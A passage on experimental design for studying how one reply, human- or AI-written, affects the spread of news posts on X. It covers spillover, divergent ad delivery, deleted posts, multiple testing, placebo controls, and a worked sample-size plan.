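Assigning whole threads solves the labelling problem, because everyone who opens a thread sees the same version. It doesn't help when people carry their suspicion from one thread to the next. In that case, researchers can assign whole communities, such as subreddits, or whole regions if people mostly talk to others nearby. On networks without clear communities, software can find groups of closely connected users. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Meta has run experiments this way and that the method works best when groups have many internal ties and few ties to each other.

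Assigning whole forums to conditions makes the effective sample much smaller. If 40 forums have 500 participants each and the correlation within a forum is 0.02, the design effect is about 11, so the 20,000 participants give about as much precision as 1,800 independent ones. Researchers should therefore assign the smallest unit that contains most of the spillover.

*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows, for a model of an online marketplace, that the usual test keeps its 5% false alarm rate despite spillover if the treatment can only push behaviour in one direction. Replies may not meet that condition, since the same reply can discourage some readers from sharing and provoke others to share.

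### When arms reach different people

Donati and Song took steps to keep Facebook from showing each arm of their experiment to a different kind of person. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare different versions of a campaign. The researchers checked 86 characteristics of the people reached, including 72 that Meta's software uses to summarise users' behaviour. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The share was 0.16% in tests that compared people eligible for an advertisement with a random group from whom Meta withheld it.

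An advertiser's settings greatly affect balance. Among tests whose versions had the same audience, budget and bidding, 14.4% of differences exceeded 0.2 when Meta optimised for purchases or similar actions, compared with 5.1% when it optimised for awareness. Burtch and colleagues recommend optimising for reach, choosing the placement by hand, showing each person the advertisement about once, and changing only the content between versions. They found no clear sign of imbalance in the 20 past tests closest to this design, or in one they ran themselves. Most of the team worked for Meta, but they also say no setting can guarantee balance.

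Outsiders can see only the age and gender of the people reached. Burtch and colleagues advise them to check that no t-statistic for a difference in age or gender between arms exceeds 1.5, because when one did, hidden characteristics tended to be unbalanced. Donati and Song's arms look well balanced in tests that allow for variation between advertisements. Their rounded figures suggest that ordinary tests would give t-statistics above 1.5, partly because tiny differences are detectable in a sample of a million people. Men made up 52.2% of the control arm and 52.5% of the opposing arm. Even if men were twice as likely as women to click, this difference would raise clicks by only 0.2%, compared with the measured 15%. Researchers should therefore look at the size of an imbalance as well as its t-statistic.

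### Posts that disappear

Dropping posts that authors delete or platforms hide can bias a comparison, just as the cut on later views could in the Polish experiment. Even a few missing posts can change the result. Suppose each arm has 1,000 eligible posts, and the outcome is whether a post gets at least 100 reposts. Authors delete 50 treated posts and 20 control posts before the count. Of the remaining posts, 114 treated (12%) and 98 control (10%) reach 100 reposts, a gap of 2 percentage points. If all the deleted control posts would have reached 100 and none of the deleted treated posts would have, the gap becomes −0.4 points. In the opposite case, it is 6.6 points. The data therefore don't show whether the reply raised or lowered the share of posts reaching 100 reposts, even before allowing for chance.

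Keeping each post's last recorded count avoids most of this uncertainty. Researchers should also compare the number of missing posts between arms. If one arm had 50 missing posts and the other had 20, that would be evidence that the reply had an effect, because a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

### Many outcomes and repeated looks

A study that tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if there are no real effects. Preregistration helps because researchers publish their main outcome, exclusions and method of analysis before collecting data. If they plan many tests, they still need to correct for the number of tests.

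The Holm method is a common correction for multiple tests. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The first two pass, but 0.03 is above 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025, so the last two fail. Keeping 80% power at the strictest of these thresholds requires about 42% more people than a single test at 0.05, which is a good reason to have few main outcomes.

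Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant raises the false alarm rate, just as testing many outcomes does. Five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise it to about 14%. Researchers should fix the sample size in advance or use a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks.

### Controls that expose a false effect

Comparing a machine-written reply with a human-written one that takes the same stance shows whether machine authorship matters. An irrelevant reply, such as a question about where a photograph was taken, shows the effect of gaining any reply at all, because it raises the comment count and takes up space without disputing anything. If an irrelevant reply lowers a post's spread as much as an opposing one does, the argument didn't cause the drop.

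A trial with two identical arms tests the study itself. *When Does Interference Matter?* reports that companies routinely run such trials to check their software. Any real difference between the arms must come from faulty assignment, delivery or data collection. A single trial catches only large faults, since a sound system will still produce a significant difference 5% of the time. Researchers can check their statistics more thoroughly by assigning old posts to imaginary arms 1,000 times and counting the significant results, which should number about 50.

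The same idea can be used to test a finished experiment. Donati and Song repeatedly reassigned the arm labels to see how large a difference chance could produce. For every effect that was significant in their main analysis, fewer than 2% of the reassignments gave an effect at least as large in the same direction.

### A complete plan for live news posts

The following plan tests how one reply changes the spread of a news post on X. Forty news outlets take part, with the consent and public notices such a study needs. Each outlet contributes 200 posts over ten weeks, about three a day, and software chooses the posts by a fixed rule.

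| Arm | What the study adds ten minutes after publication |
|---|---|
| No reply | Nothing |
| Irrelevant | A harmless question written by a person |
| Human | An opposing reply written by a person |
| Machine | An opposing reply written by a model, unlabelled |
| Labelled machine | The same kind of machine reply, marked as AI-written |

The outlets share each story with the team before publishing it, so the team can prepare every version of the reply in time. The human and machine replies make the same objection at about the same length, and an editor checks that the objection is accurate. A volunteer who agrees with the objection is ready to post whichever version the software picks. The outlet then answers each study reply with the same short acknowledgement, because X ranks a reply near the top when the post's author has answered it. Otherwise, too few people might see the reply for it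 to have any effect.

The software assigns each post, with its whole thread, to one arm. It takes each outlet's posts in groups of five and randomly assigns one to each arm, so differences between outlets and changes to X's ranking affect all arms about equally. Such changes are likely. Reddit, for example, altered its award notifications halfway through Oda and colleagues' data collection. Study posts from the same outlet appear at least six hours apart. The team also records the next ordinary post from each outlet to see whether an argument under one post affects another.

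The main outcome is the logarithm of views after seven days. Nearly every post has some views, so zeros aren't a problem. Secondary outcomes are total views, reposts, replies between people and moderators' minutes. The main comparisons are between machine-written and irrelevant replies, to measure the effect of disputing the post, and between machine-written and human-written replies, to measure the effect of authorship. The team analyses every assigned post, including those where the volunteer failed to reply, and uses the last recorded count for deleted posts.

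**Sample size.** The team needs 1,600 posts in each of the five arms, or 8,000 in all. This assumes that final log views have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.7 with the combination of first-ten-minute views and the outlet's past results. Adjusting for those two predictors leaves a standard deviation of about 1.43. With 97.5% confidence intervals to allow for the two main comparisons, the team has about a 91% chance of detecting a 20% rise in either. Before starting, it checks these assumptions on the outlets' old posts and runs the 1,000 imaginary assignments. If the remaining standard deviation is 1.6, it needs about 2,000 posts per arm.

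View counts don't measure credibility, so a separate survey shows 3,500 people the same kinds of threads, with 700 in each arm. Each person rates ten posts drawn at random from a large pool. If the arms don't truly differ, this gives about an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.1 standard deviations or more, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's ratings. At $2 per person, the survey costs $7,000 before recruitment fees.

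The live study ends when it reaches the planned number of posts, and nobody compares views between arms before then. An independent monitor can stop it early if replies lead to threats or harassment, but not because the results look promising or disappointing. If X suspends the accounts, the team reports the data it has and why the study stopped.

The team concludes that there is no meaningful effect if the whole confidence interval for the change in typical views lies between a 17% fall and a 20% rise, which are equally large changes on the logarithmic scale. The team sets these limits in advance by judging how large a change an editor or platform would act on, and another team might choose a narrower range. With 1,600 posts per arm, an estimated rise of 3% would have an interval from about −8% to +15%, which is within the limits. An estimated rise of 9% would have an interval from about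 −3% to +22%. That result would be inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter.
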